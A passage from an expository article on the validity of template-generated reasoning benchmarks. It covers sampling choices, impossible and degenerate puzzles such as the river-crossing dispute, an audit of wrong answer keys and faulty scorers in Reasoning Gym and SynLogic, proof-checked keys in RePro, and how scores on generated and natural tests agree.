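The restriction can be deliberate. Zhang and colleagues removed variation in language so that a wrong answer would point to a failure of logic. Richardson and Sabharwal left the verbs out of their food rules partly because longer sentences would have exceeded some of their models' input limits. Both choices are reasonable for a claim about deduction.

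Fixed sentence frames become a problem when the claim is about reasoning "in natural language". People express the same rule with "unless", "only if" or "except on Sundays", and working out what such a phrase means is part of the skill. A test that always uses "if … then" suffers from construct underrepresentation, because a model could get every question right and still misread an ordinary contract. The test needs more sentence frames, not just new names and nouns, and accuracy should be reported for each frame because the average can conceal one that the model misreads.

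### Natural frequencies or even coverage

An author who has noticed the sampling problem still has to choose the probabilities. Two sensible options are to match how often each type of problem arises in practice and to cover all the types equally. Suppose a model's accuracy depends on the number of steps in a problem, and most of the problems people bring to it are short:

| Steps | Accuracy | Share of natural problems | Share under even coverage |
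|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 15% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Overall accuracy | | 95.7% | 83.0% |

Both totals are correct. The 95.7% predicts how often the model will be right in use, if the shares are accurate and the test problems of each length resemble the natural ones. The 83% depends on how the author divided the problems into types, so it doesn't predict performance in any real situation.

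Even coverage is better for finding weaknesses. In a test of 1,000 questions at natural frequencies, only 50 would have three steps, and the 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the questions were independent. Even coverage supplies 333 such questions and cuts the margin to about 5 points. The evaluator can still estimate performance in use by weighting the accuracy for each type, aₖ, by its natural share, wₖ:

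expected accuracy = Σ wₖaₖ

This makes even coverage more flexible when the natural shares are known or might become known later. But the weights can't correct a mismatch within a type. GSM-Symbolic kept the steps of its original questions but shifted the numbers upwards, and no weighting by number of steps would undo that.

"Even" also needs a definition. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if every possible SimpleLogic puzzle were equally likely, more than 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, the maximum for both, because there are vastly more ways to fill a large puzzle than a small one. They therefore drew the numbers of adjectives and rules evenly, which covers different sizes well but makes each small puzzle far more likely than each large one.

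A third option is to concentrate on the hardest problems. Richardson and Sabharwal argue that a model must solve these before anyone can say it has learned a general method. They are right, since a model that handles only easy cases may be using a method that works only on those cases. But many SAT problems that arise in practice are easy, as Cook and Mitchell note. A model that fails on the hard problems near 4.26 clauses per variable might therefore still be adequate for a practical task such as timetabling.

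## Impossible, ambiguous and degenerate instances

Some of the questions a generator draws may be unusable, however well the author chooses the probabilities. An ill-posed instance has no answer, or has several but is scored as if it had only one. A degenerate instance has a correct answer, but a solver can reach it without the step the author meant to test.

Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, designed their generator of questions about pictures to avoid both faults. One of their examples is "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" Whether this is a good question depends on the picture:

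| Objects in the picture | Status of the question |
|---|---|
| A sphere, a red cube to its right, a blue cube to its left | Sound (the answer is red) |
| A sphere, a red cube and a blue cube to its right | Ill-posed (two answers) |
| A sphere, a red cube to its left | Ill-posed (no answer) |
| A sphere, a red cube to its right, no other cube | Degenerate |

In the last picture, a model that ignores the sphere and names the colour of the only cube will be right.

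Ill-posed instances usually lower scores and degenerate ones raise them, so a total score can look right even if much of the test is bad. Suppose 10% of a test's questions are impossible and 20% are degenerate. A model that solves 60% of the sound questions, all of the degenerate ones and none of the impossible ones scores 62%. On the same test, models that solve 20% and 90% of the sound questions score 34% and 83%, so a 70-point gap shrinks to 49 points.

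CLEVR's generator can detect these faults because it keeps a full record of every picture and turns each question into a small program that runs on that record. If a step that needs one cube finds two, the question is ill-posed. The generator fills a template's slots step by step and abandons a combination as soon as it conflicts with the picture, such as when the question mentions a sphere and there is none. Filling all the slots at random and discarding the bad questions would take too long, because a template can have up to 19 slots and most combinations fail. Johnson and colleagues also left small gaps between objects, so that viewers would rarely have to guess whether a cube was to the right of a sphere or directly behind it.

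### Constraints that authors leave out

A template for word problems has no picture to check against. It has only the constraints that its author wrote down, and authors easily forget the ones that seem obvious:

| Question | Draw that breaks it | Computed answer | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus carries {p} people. A quarter of them get off. How many stay on? | p = 30 | 22.5 people | p is a multiple of 4 |
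| Maya's pencil question | 2 boxes of 6, gift of 30 | −18 pencils | gift < boxes × size |
| A shirt costs ${p}. A coupon takes ${d} off. What does the shirt cost now? | p = 10, d = 25 | −$15 | d < p |

If the bus can carry any number of people from 20 to 59, three-quarters of the draws leave a fractional number on board. Without its constraint, the pencil template would give a negative answer for 72 of its 960 combinations. Checking each slot separately would not catch these, since 2 boxes, 6 pencils to a box and a gift of 30 are each reasonable numbers.

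The program computes −18 without raising an error and stores it as the answer key. A model then gets credit for replying "−18" but not for pointing out that Maya has only 12 pencils to give away.

Discarding draws that break a constraint makes some values rarer, as it did with small totals in the pencil template. An author who wants all shirt prices to be equally common should therefore draw the price first and then a coupon that fits.

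In puzzles, the missing constraint may be a mathematical result that the author doesn't know. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, include a puzzle in which the solver must measure out an exact amount of water with two unmarked jugs. With capacities c₁ and c₂, a target g is possible only if

g ≤ max(c₁, c₂) and gcd(c₁, c₂) divides g,

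where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Jugs of 3 and 5 litres can produce 4 litres. Jugs of 4 and 6 litres can never produce 5, because filling, emptying and pouring always leave an even number of litres in each jug. Nothing about the numbers 4, 6 and 5 would alert someone skimming through the instances.

### The river crossing with no solution

A public dispute in June 2025 centred on a condition of this kind. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. The researchers were at Apple, and several had worked on GSM-Symbolic. They reported that accuracy on every puzzle collapsed to zero beyond a certain size, and concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

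One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones.

Six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent. Starting with all the agents on the near bank, the boat can form at most three pairs on the far bank, by taking three agents to join their actors. The boat can then return safely only with all three agents, which makes no progress, or with one pair, which leaves two pairs across and four on the near bank. The boat can't hold all four remaining agents, and taking only some of them would leave their actors unprotected. The only safe trip takes one pair across again, so the group never gets more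 than three pairs across. With five pairs, only three agents would remain at that stage, and the boat could take them all.

A computer search can show that the puzzle is impossible without this argument. Twelve people and a boat can be arranged across the two banks in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, so checking every possible route is almost instant. The original study nevertheless included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and scored the models as failing them.

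Lawsen (2025) pointed this out on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen claims that models received zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so. The scores don't show whether any did, since a model that broke the rules and one that said "this has no solution" would both have received zero.

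In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that the "puzzle dynamics" change at that size because a boat for four becomes the best choice. This explanation is strange because the removed puzzles had no solution. They also argue that their finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. This is a fair defence for the models they tested, since impossible puzzles with six pairs cannot explain failures with three.

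### Whether the answers were too long

Lawsen had a separate objection about Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with disks and pegs. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. They could write at most 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce one at a time. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move. The last column below gives the chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others:

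| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% |

The limit rules out 13 disks, but most models had collapsed before nine disks. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen put the limit much lower by assuming that models rewrote the whole list of moves after every move. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers objected, and argued instead that models choose to stop early. In one published example, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

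Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves rather than the incomplete lists that a model would leave if it stopped early. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. This is good evidence against the length explanation, at least for puzzles of about this size.

Small mistakes that add up explain the result more easily. In the table, the model is equally reliable on every move, yet its chance of success drops from 73% to 8% between five and eight disks. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show that a model has lost its method or never had one. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so it always chose the most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky sampling but not consistent mistakes. Giving the models the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help either, which suggests that they had trouble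 carrying out the steps, not just discovering them.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing the program shows knowledge of the method, but it is a textbook example that a model could have memorised. The program also tracks the disks for the model, and tracking them was a large part of what the original test measured.

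### Tests with solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. A boat for two can take up to three pairs across, a boat for three can take up to five, and a boat for four can take any number. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, although most models in the original study had failed with three pairs and a boat of that size. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

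The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Partners always stay together, so the solver never has to work out who can safely be left with whom. These puzzles are close to degenerate as tests of planning, and Shojaee and colleagues have a point when they call a boat for four less suitable. The result does show that a model can list about 200 correct moves when the pattern is simple.

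The same researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so it didn't need to give one long answer. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) chose Tower of Hanoi for *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* because it always has a solution. They found the same collapse in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, although none of the answers reached the length limit.

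Su and colleagues then let two of the models make one move at a time in a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. A single mistake no longer ruined the attempt, yet the models did worse and often cycled through the same positions. This suggests that isolated mistakes don't explain all the failures. But the researchers ran each test only once, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

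The impossible puzzles therefore invalidate part of the River Crossing evidence, and Gemini's success shows that not all reasoning models fail with three pairs. The finding that models collapse on Tower of Hanoi has held up better. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported sharp declines in performance across nine puzzles for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These results support the claim that the models become unreliable on long or tightly constrained puzzles, but not the broader claim that they cannot reason.

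Later generators can avoid the original mistake by solving every puzzle before using it. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) did this for new versions of the same four puzzles, using breadth-first search. This method examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on, until it finds the goal or runs out of positions.

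Their collection still contained degenerate puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the solver has to swap red and blue pieces along a line. The small models that Mannem and colleagues trained solved about 1% of the held-out puzzles of the sizes they had trained on, and every puzzle the models solved started with the pieces already in their final positions.

### Stories that don't establish what a character saw

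A program can check for a puzzle's solution using only the rules, but a story may leave out something the program assumes. ToMi, a generated test from 2019, imitates the Sally–Anne test that psychologists use with children. Sally leaves a toy in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, she should look in the basket, because she doesn't know that Anne moved the toy. ToMi also includes second-order questions, such as "Where does Anne believe Sally will look for celery?", an example from *TimeToM* (2024).

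A similar story is ambiguous because it doesn't say where one of the containers is. Ava and Ben are in the kitchen, where there is an apple in a basket. Ben goes into the garden. Ava moves the apple to a crate. Where will Ben look for the apple? If the crate is in the kitchen, he will look in the basket. If the crate is in the garden, he probably saw Ava put the apple in it and will look there. A reader who thinks of crates as garden objects could easily choose the answer that the generator marks wrong.

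*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) found that ToMi, whose templates fill stories with randomly chosen objects, containers and rooms, sometimes leaves a container's location unclear. Some of these stories reveal the location later, though ToMi's designers did not specifically plan this, and others never do. Even when the location is given, the solver has to connect it to an earlier event, which is an auxiliary demand in a test of reasoning about beliefs.

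Other researchers published a corrected version that states where the containers are and fixes wrong answer keys for some second-order questions. *Think Twice* (2023) gives an example of the new wording: "The ball is in the basket. The basket is in the front yard." This is stilted, but it makes the test more valid because it makes clear who could have seen what.

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) describes ToMi as an attempt to repair an earlier test, in which statistical patterns had let models answer without considering anyone's beliefs. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) objects that several ToMi questions still don't test the intended behaviour. For example, a question about a character who watched the whole story can be answered from the object's current location alone. Such a question is degenerate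 as a test of false beliefs, but it is a useful control because a model that always names the original location will get it wrong.

### Ambiguity that readers notice and ambiguity that they miss

Human readers can catch many of these problems. *SimpleToM* (2024), which tests similar reasoning with stories that language models wrote, kept a story only if all three people who checked it judged every part valid. This left 1,147 of the original 3,600 stories. Careful readers would probably also question the NoOp problem about bread that the buyers might give away.

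Readers are less reliable at spotting ambiguity when common sense fills the gap. If all three reviewers assume that the crate is in the kitchen, none of them will report an ambiguity. This may not matter for a claim about understanding ordinary stories, because a question that everyone reads the same way is clear enough. It matters more for a claim about strict deduction, because the text doesn't imply the expected answer.

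Reviewers can also miss a second solution because they stop after confirming the first. Suppose a puzzle says that if Ben comes to a party, Ana comes too, and that at least one of Ben and Cara comes. It then asks who comes. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ standing for Ana, Ben and Cara coming, the conditions are

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

Utsho and colleagues use this formula as an example of a satisfiability problem and give a solution in which Ana and Cara come but Ben doesn't. A reviewer will find that this solution meets both conditions, but so do three others: Cara alone, Ana with Ben, and all three together. This is harmless if the scorer accepts any solution, but a scorer that stores only "Ana and Cara" will mark three correct answers wrong.

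A program can test for a unique answer in three steps:

1. Search for a solution. If there is none, the puzzle is impossible. Here the search might find Ana and Cara.
2. Forbid that solution by adding the condition "not (Ana and Cara come and Ben does not)".
3. Search again. If the program finds another solution, such as Cara alone, the answer isn't unique.

The author can repair the puzzle by adding that Cara does not come. Ben must then come, so Ana must come too. When the program excludes this solution and searches again, it finds no other, which proves that the answer is unique.

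The program should forbid the answer to the question, which may be only part of the solution. Suppose the added clue is that Ben comes, and the question is whether Ana comes. There are two solutions because Cara may or may not come, but Ana comes in both, so the question is sound. The program should test this by adding "Ana does not come" and confirming that no solution remains.

The same search can find degenerate instances. The author removes a clue that the solver is supposed to need and repeats the search. If the answer is still unique, the clue was unnecessary. In CLEVR's example, this means deleting "to the right of the sphere" and checking whether the picture contains only one cube.

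These searches work on the formal version of a problem, so they can't detect information that the generator left out of the text. If the generator's data places Ava's crate in the kitchen, the program will find a unique answer even if the story omits the crate's location. Human readers should therefore solve the problem from the text alone before they see the answer key.

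## Wrong answer keys and faulty scorers

A puzzle can have exactly one solution and still come with the wrong answer key. A program that works out the answers avoids the occasional slip of a tired question writer, but it repeats any mistake in its code every time it runs. Generating answers with a program therefore doesn't guarantee that the data is "correct by construction", although people often assume it does.

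Four things have to agree in each instance: the problem the program sampled, the text the solver sees, the stored answer key and the scorer. In Maya's question, the sampled problem is 4 boxes of 12 pencils and a gift of 9, so the key is 39. If a bug prints "10 pencils" in the text, the key still fits the sampled problem but not the text. If the rule that computes the key adds the 9 instead of subtracting it, the key is wrong for both. A scorer that reads only the last number in a response can reject a correct answer even when the other three agree. Computing the key by program ensures only that it matches the sampled problem, and only if the rule is right.

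### An audit of two libraries

In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues published an audit of these links, using a method they had developed while writing the 50 generators of *Reasoning Core*. GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 reviewed the source code, sample questions, keys and scorers. Separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, answered questions at the two lowest difficulty settings, where errors are easiest to identify. If an answer got less than full marks, Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 and then a person examined the case. The researchers reproduced each confirmed fault by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and wrote a test to catch any recurrence. They never treated a model's judgement as proof of a fault.

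They found and corrected several faults in their own generators, such as places where Python's arithmetic differs from ordinary mathematical notation. They then applied the method to Reasoning Gym, Stojanovski and colleagues' library, and to SynLogic, a 2025 collection of generators for logic games. Using criteria they call conservative, they confirmed material faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. All these faults affect the default settings.

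The audit was neither independent nor blinded. Sileo and colleagues were comparing the two libraries with their own, which they had already corrected, and they say the counts don't establish a ranking of quality. They may have looked harder for faults in other people's code. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison between libraries, but a weaker reason to doubt the individual faults, which anyone can check because the audit describes each one and identifies the version of the code.

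The counts could also be too low. Haiku's answers could expose a fault only by losing marks, so only the code review could catch a scorer that gives everyone full marks. Using only the lowest settings also hides faults that appear in larger problems. A few of the listed faults are minor, though. For example, one SynLogic generator treats the Great Wall of China as visible from space, which affects only the questions that use that statement.

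### Keys that contradict the question

SynLogic's futoshiki generator stores a wrong answer key for most of its puzzles. In futoshiki, the solver completes a square grid so that each number appears once in every row and column and the numbers obey inequality signs between some neighbouring cells (Haraguchi, 2013, *The Number of Inequality Signs in the Design of Futoshiki Puzzle*).

SynLogic's program first fills in a valid grid, then chooses each sign at random without looking at the numbers on either side. Each sign has a one-half chance of agreeing with the grid. With the default of four signs, the chance that all of them agree is

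(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

The other 15 of the 16 stored grids break at least one of the signs in their own puzzle. In a grid of two rows, for example, the program might store 1 2 above 2 1 but print a sign requiring the top left number to be greater than the top right one. The only correct solution is 2 1 above 1 2, and a scorer that compares it with the stored grid will mark it wrong. In *reasoning gym intro* (2025), one of Reasoning Gym's developers describes contributing a separate futoshiki generator. The audit lists no fault in that one.

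Reasoning Gym's syllogism generator has a subtler problem, a missing rule of logic. Consider this argument:

> Some pets are cats. Some dogs are pets. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. "Pets" is the middle term, the one that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. In a valid syllogism, at least one premise must distribute the middle term, which means making a claim about every member of its class. Neither premise here is about all pets. *Syllogistic Fallacy 2*, a Lander University teaching page, lists this form as a case of the undistributed middle.

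The audited checker tests the distribution of the terms in the conclusion but not of the middle term. The conclusion above makes no claim about all dogs or all cats, so it passes that test. Sileo and colleagues found that the generator labels arguments with an undistributed middle as valid, so a solver who applies the full rules loses marks.

The family-relations generator in Reasoning Gym answers some questions backwards. In an example from *training family relationships 4*, a published dataset made with this generator, John and Isabella have a child, Edward, who is married to Victoria. The question asks what Isabella is to Edward, and the key, "mother", is correct. If the question asked what Victoria is to Isabella, the answer would be "daughter-in-law", but the audited code would store "mother-in-law", which is what Isabella is to Victoria. The error arises only when the second person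 named in the question is a parent of the first person's spouse, so a reader could see many correct items before finding a wrong one.

The other key errors include these:

| Library | What the question asks | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Business days between two dates | Prints the starting year for both dates, even if the interval ends in the next year |
| Reasoning Gym | Number of rectangles in a drawing | Counts the rectangles it drew and misses any that their overlaps create |
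| Reasoning Gym | A power of a negative number | Prints −2², which is −4 by convention, but stores the value of (−2)², which is 4 |
| SynLogic | Properties of an object after an exchange | Uses colours, smells and origins that the text never mentions |
| SynLogic | All the squares that must contain mines | Stores only those that the simplest rule can find |
| SynLogic | Positions for stars that may not touch | Stores a fixed answer in which two stars touch diagonally |

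The calendar error would survive a check of the arithmetic, because the program calculates correctly with dates that the solver never sees.

### Scorers that accept or reject too much

A faulty scorer can ruin an instance whose question and key are both correct. One Reasoning Gym task asks a true-or-false question about the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The scorer converts both the response and the key into Python's true-or-false values before comparing them. Python converts any nonempty text to "true", including the word "False", so a model gets full marks for any nonempty response, even a wrong or irrelevant one.

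In one default mode of an integration task, the program creates undefined functions named "sin" and "cos" instead of using the real sine and cosine. The mathematics software may fail to integrate these and return the integral unsolved, which the program then stores as the key. The scorer checks an answer by differentiating it, and differentiating an unsolved integral gives back the original expression, so the scorer accepts this useless key. Full marks from its own scorer therefore don't show that a key is right.

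Six other Reasoning Gym generators have the opposite fault. They store one answer and reject others that may be equally valid. In one, the solver must propose an input to a program, but the scorer never runs the program on that input. Another, a number-grid puzzle called survo, compares the solver's grid cell by cell with a single stored grid. In a third, the solver must decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, without being told the shift. Every shift yields some text, so the solver can identify the right one only by assuming that the message is in English. This is the mildest case, because that assumption seems fair.

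Sileo and colleagues did not count these six among the 13 because a more general scorer could accept the alternatives. Counting them would bring the total to 19 of 105. The distinction matters less to someone using the scores, since a correct answer can lose marks either way. According to Reasoning Gym's package description, tasks such as Countdown have many correct solutions, and the library already offers a standard interface for checking a solution directly, which can avoid the problem.

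Ten of SynLogic's generators don't establish that a solution is unique either, but a scorer can generally check any proposed solution against the task's rules. The single stored answer becomes a problem if a developer trains a model to reproduce it exactly.

### Whether the faults are still there

The audit covers one snapshot of each library: commit 49b0713 of Reasoning Gym and commit d8c527f of SynLogic. Sileo and colleagues record no later repairs, but the maintainers may have fixed the faults since. Later fixes would not correct results already obtained with the faulty versions. Evaluators should therefore record the exact version they use and test it on the known faulty cases. The installation date isn't enough to identify the version, because Reasoning Gym's installable package may lag a few days behind the main code.

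Faults can also spread to projects that reuse a library. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues adapted 94 of the library's tasks to 14 languages and had native speakers check the translations in ten of those languages. If the 94 come from the same 105 tasks, they include at least two of the 13 that the audit lists, because only 92 are unlisted. Someone may have fixed these before or during the adaptation, but native speakers checking whether a question sounds natural wouldn't necessarily notice a wrong answer key.

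### Templates that language models write

People wrote most early templates by hand, but language models can now write both a template's text and its code. VarBench, a 2024 method, has a model identify the variables in a benchmark question, turn the question into a template and write a function that computes the answer. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what went wrong in their own implementation of this method.

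Some of the functions crashed because they used undefined variables or attempted impossible calculations, failures that running the code exposes. Others ran normally but returned the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example that was caught by comparing the output with the expected result. Both checks can miss a third problem, in which the template changes a number that should stay fixed. One generated question states that a week has 8 days of 24 hours each and asks for the number of hours in a week. A function could run without error and return 192, which is correct for the question as written.

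Zhou and colleagues point out that these examples are candidates, and that later checks would have removed some of them. The examples show how the process can fail, but they don't establish that the published VarBench questions contain the same errors.

A faulty new function can also pass a check against the original question. If that question asked for the total number of pencils in 2 boxes of 2, a function that added the two numbers would correctly return 4, but it would return the wrong answer for almost any other values.

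### Answer keys with a proof

*RePro* also proposes a remedy, in which a proof has to support every answer key. It uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. To create a new question, the method does the following:

1. A language model rewrites an existing problem with new numbers, constraints or a new story, and rejects versions that seem ambiguous or impossible. It is told not to supply the answer.
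2. A second model translates the new problem into a formal statement that Lean can read. The first model then compares this statement with the text three times, and any sign of a mismatch leads to rejection.
3. A third model tries up to three times to prove the statement, and Lean checks each proof.
4. A model copies the answer from the proof, without calculating anything, and checks that it is the quantity the question asks for.

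In one example, a student pays $16 for 4 sketchbooks of 80 sheets each and the question asks for the cost per sheet in cents. The formal statement is, in ordinary notation,

(16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5

The statement contains the proposed answer, so a wrong value such as 6 would make it impossible to prove.

Zhou and colleagues compared this method with VarBench and two methods that have language models rewrite questions. They used GSM8K and MATH as sources. The generation rate in the table is the share of original problems for which a method produced a new question:

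| Method | GSM8K, correct keys (%) | GSM8K, generation rate (%) | MATH, correct keys (%) | MATH, generation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| ITD | 89.1 | 100.0 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| VarBench | 95.1 | 99.6 | 87.4 | 58.8 |
| RePro | 100.0 | 88.3 | 100.0 | 59.2 |

VarBench had a lower rate of wrong answer keys than the two rewriting methods, which suggests that computing an answer with code is more reliable than having a model generate it. But nearly 5% of its GSM8K keys and more than 12% of its MATH keys were wrong.

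RePro scores 100% partly because it keeps only questions that pass much the same checks that define a correct key. Better evidence comes from people who judged 600 questions from each method without seeing the proofs or the automatic verdicts. They found no faults in the RePro questions, which makes an error rate above about 0.5% unlikely. They also agreed with the automatic verdicts in all 7,200 judgements across the four methods, which is surprising because a third of those judgements were about whether a question was clear.

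Lean guarantees that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches the text. If the formal statement had 8 sheets instead of 80, Lean would accept a proof that each sheet costs 50 cents. Only the language model's comparison could catch that error, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The same kind of mismatch caused the calendar fault in Reasoning Gym, where the program answered a different question from the one it printed.

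Requiring a proof also removes many difficult problems. The method kept 92.2% of the candidates at the easiest level of MATH but only 33.7% at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. Zhou and colleagues continued sampling until they had about 200 questions at each level of MATH, but this doesn't restore the kinds of hard problem that the system cannot translate or prove, so the resulting test may underrepresent the construct. Some losses are also unrelated to mathematics. With a different prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, stray formatting markers accounted for more than 94% of failed proofs.

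Reliable keys make it easier to interpret a fall in scores. Zhou and colleagues tested small open models, up to 14 billion parameters, on the original MATH problems and the verified rewrites. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points at the easiest level, and Llama-3.2-3B did worse at every level, losing up to 15.1 points. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain these drops. Larger numbers don't seem to explain them either, since the change in a problem's largest number barely correlated with the loss in accuracy (0.01). The length of the new solution correlated weakly with the loss (0.17), so some of the rewrites may have been harder. Some models improved on the rewrites, often because the new wording was clearer.

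### How a wrong key changes the score

Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted templates, and three of them always store a wrong answer key. A perfect solver would score 97%. Generating more instances from each template would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct it, because every new instance of those three templates would also have a wrong key.

A solver that makes the same mistakes as the generator does better. If k is the share of templates with wrong keys, a is the solver's accuracy on the others and s is how often it gives the stored wrong answer, then

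score = (1 − k)a + ks

Compare three solvers when k is 3%:

| Solver | Accuracy on the 97 sound templates | Gives the stored wrong answer on the other three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Never | 97.0% |
| B | 98% | Always | 98.1% |
| C | 60% | Never | 58.2% |

B outranks A although it is worse at the task. This could easily happen with real models. People often accept syllogisms with an undistributed middle, and a model that has learned this error from their writing would gain marks on the faulty syllogism task. Training on a faulty generator makes this even more likely. A model trained on the family-relations generator is rewarded for answering in-law questions backwards, and would then do well on a test from the same generator.

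Wrong keys matter most when models are close to perfect. C loses only 1.8 points, which hardly changes anyone's opinion of it. A solver with 99% accuracy on the sound templates would score 96.0% if it never gave the stored wrong answers, and wrong keys would cause about three-quarters of its apparent errors.

The audit's figures can't replace the 3% in this example. It found 13 faulty tasks out of 105, but most of the faults affect only some instances and a few raise scores, so a perfect solver would not necessarily score 88%. The Game of Life scorer, for example, would give every solver that writes anything almost one unearned point out of 100 if all 105 tasks counted equally.

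### Errors in hand-written tests

Hand-written tests also have wrong answer keys, sometimes far more than template-generated tests do. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 review, HLE-Verified, which found that more than 92% of the exam's mathematics problems were valid but only 59.6% of the answers were.

If 150 of 5,000 hand-written questions had wrong keys, a perfect solver would again score 97%. But to gain from those errors, a model would have to share 150 largely unrelated mistakes instead of three. The errors would also be harder to find, because the perfect solver's 150 failures would look unrelated. On the generated test, it would fail all 50 instances of each of three templates and pass everything else, which would point to the faulty code. The generated test is also easier to repair, because correcting one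 rule fixes every instance of a template.

Errors in tests built from human work are sometimes unevenly distributed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks based on problems reported in real software projects. A scorer runs tests on each proposed fix. Language models judged that the tests would reject a valid fix in 55% of 2,001 tasks. About half of these verdicts involved tests that required behaviour the problem report did not request.

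The faults were concentrated in tasks that seemed hard. In the original collection, the reviewers found them in 74% of the tasks that the model being studied never solved, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. The verdicts came from language models and some may be wrong, but the results of repairing the tasks support them. After the researchers added the missing requirements to the problem descriptions, the model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times out of eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

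The opposite mistake, passing a wrong fix, was spread more evenly across tasks. In a cleaned version of the collection, at least 26.1% of the 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests were judged wrong. These wrong fixes came from 224 of the 432 tasks that had any passing fix, so removing a few bad tasks would not have eliminated them.

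## Whether scores on generated items match scores on natural problems

A generated test can have correct answer keys and a sound scorer but still be a poor guide to how models handle natural problems. Researchers have compared scores on generated and natural questions in tests of reading, language, images and tables, with very mixed results.

### Three kinds of agreement

Besides agreeing on systems' ranking or on their scores, two tests can agree on how much a change to a system helps. An invented example shows how the three can come apart:

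| | Natural test (%) | Generated test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 70 | 40 |
| Model C | 80 | 50 |
| Model A after training on generated items | 61 | 55 |

The generated and natural tests rank A, B and C in the same order, but scores are 30 points lower on the generated test. Training then moves A ahead of C on the generated test but barely raises A's score on the natural test.

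Concurrence is about the ranking only. One way to measure it is Kendall's τ, which compares the systems two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0 means both tests put half of the pairs in the same order, as would happen by chance, and a τ of 0.8 means they do so for 90%. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it also reflects the size of the gaps between scores. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r applied to ranks. None of the three would change if every score on one test fell by 30 points, so a high value is no evidence that the two tests give similar scores.

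### Reading tests and bAbI

The term "concurrence" comes from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* by Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), who measured it with both r and τ. They compared 32 question-answering tests using 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. An approach is a model design plus a training procedure, and they trained each one separately on each test's own training questions. They therefore tested whether better approaches stay better from test to test, not whether a finished model does. As a rough guide, they called a τ above 0.8 high.

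Tests with human-written questions mostly agreed with each other. SQuAD, in which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, had a τ between 0.77 and 0.94 with five others, even though some of those used news articles or real search queries.

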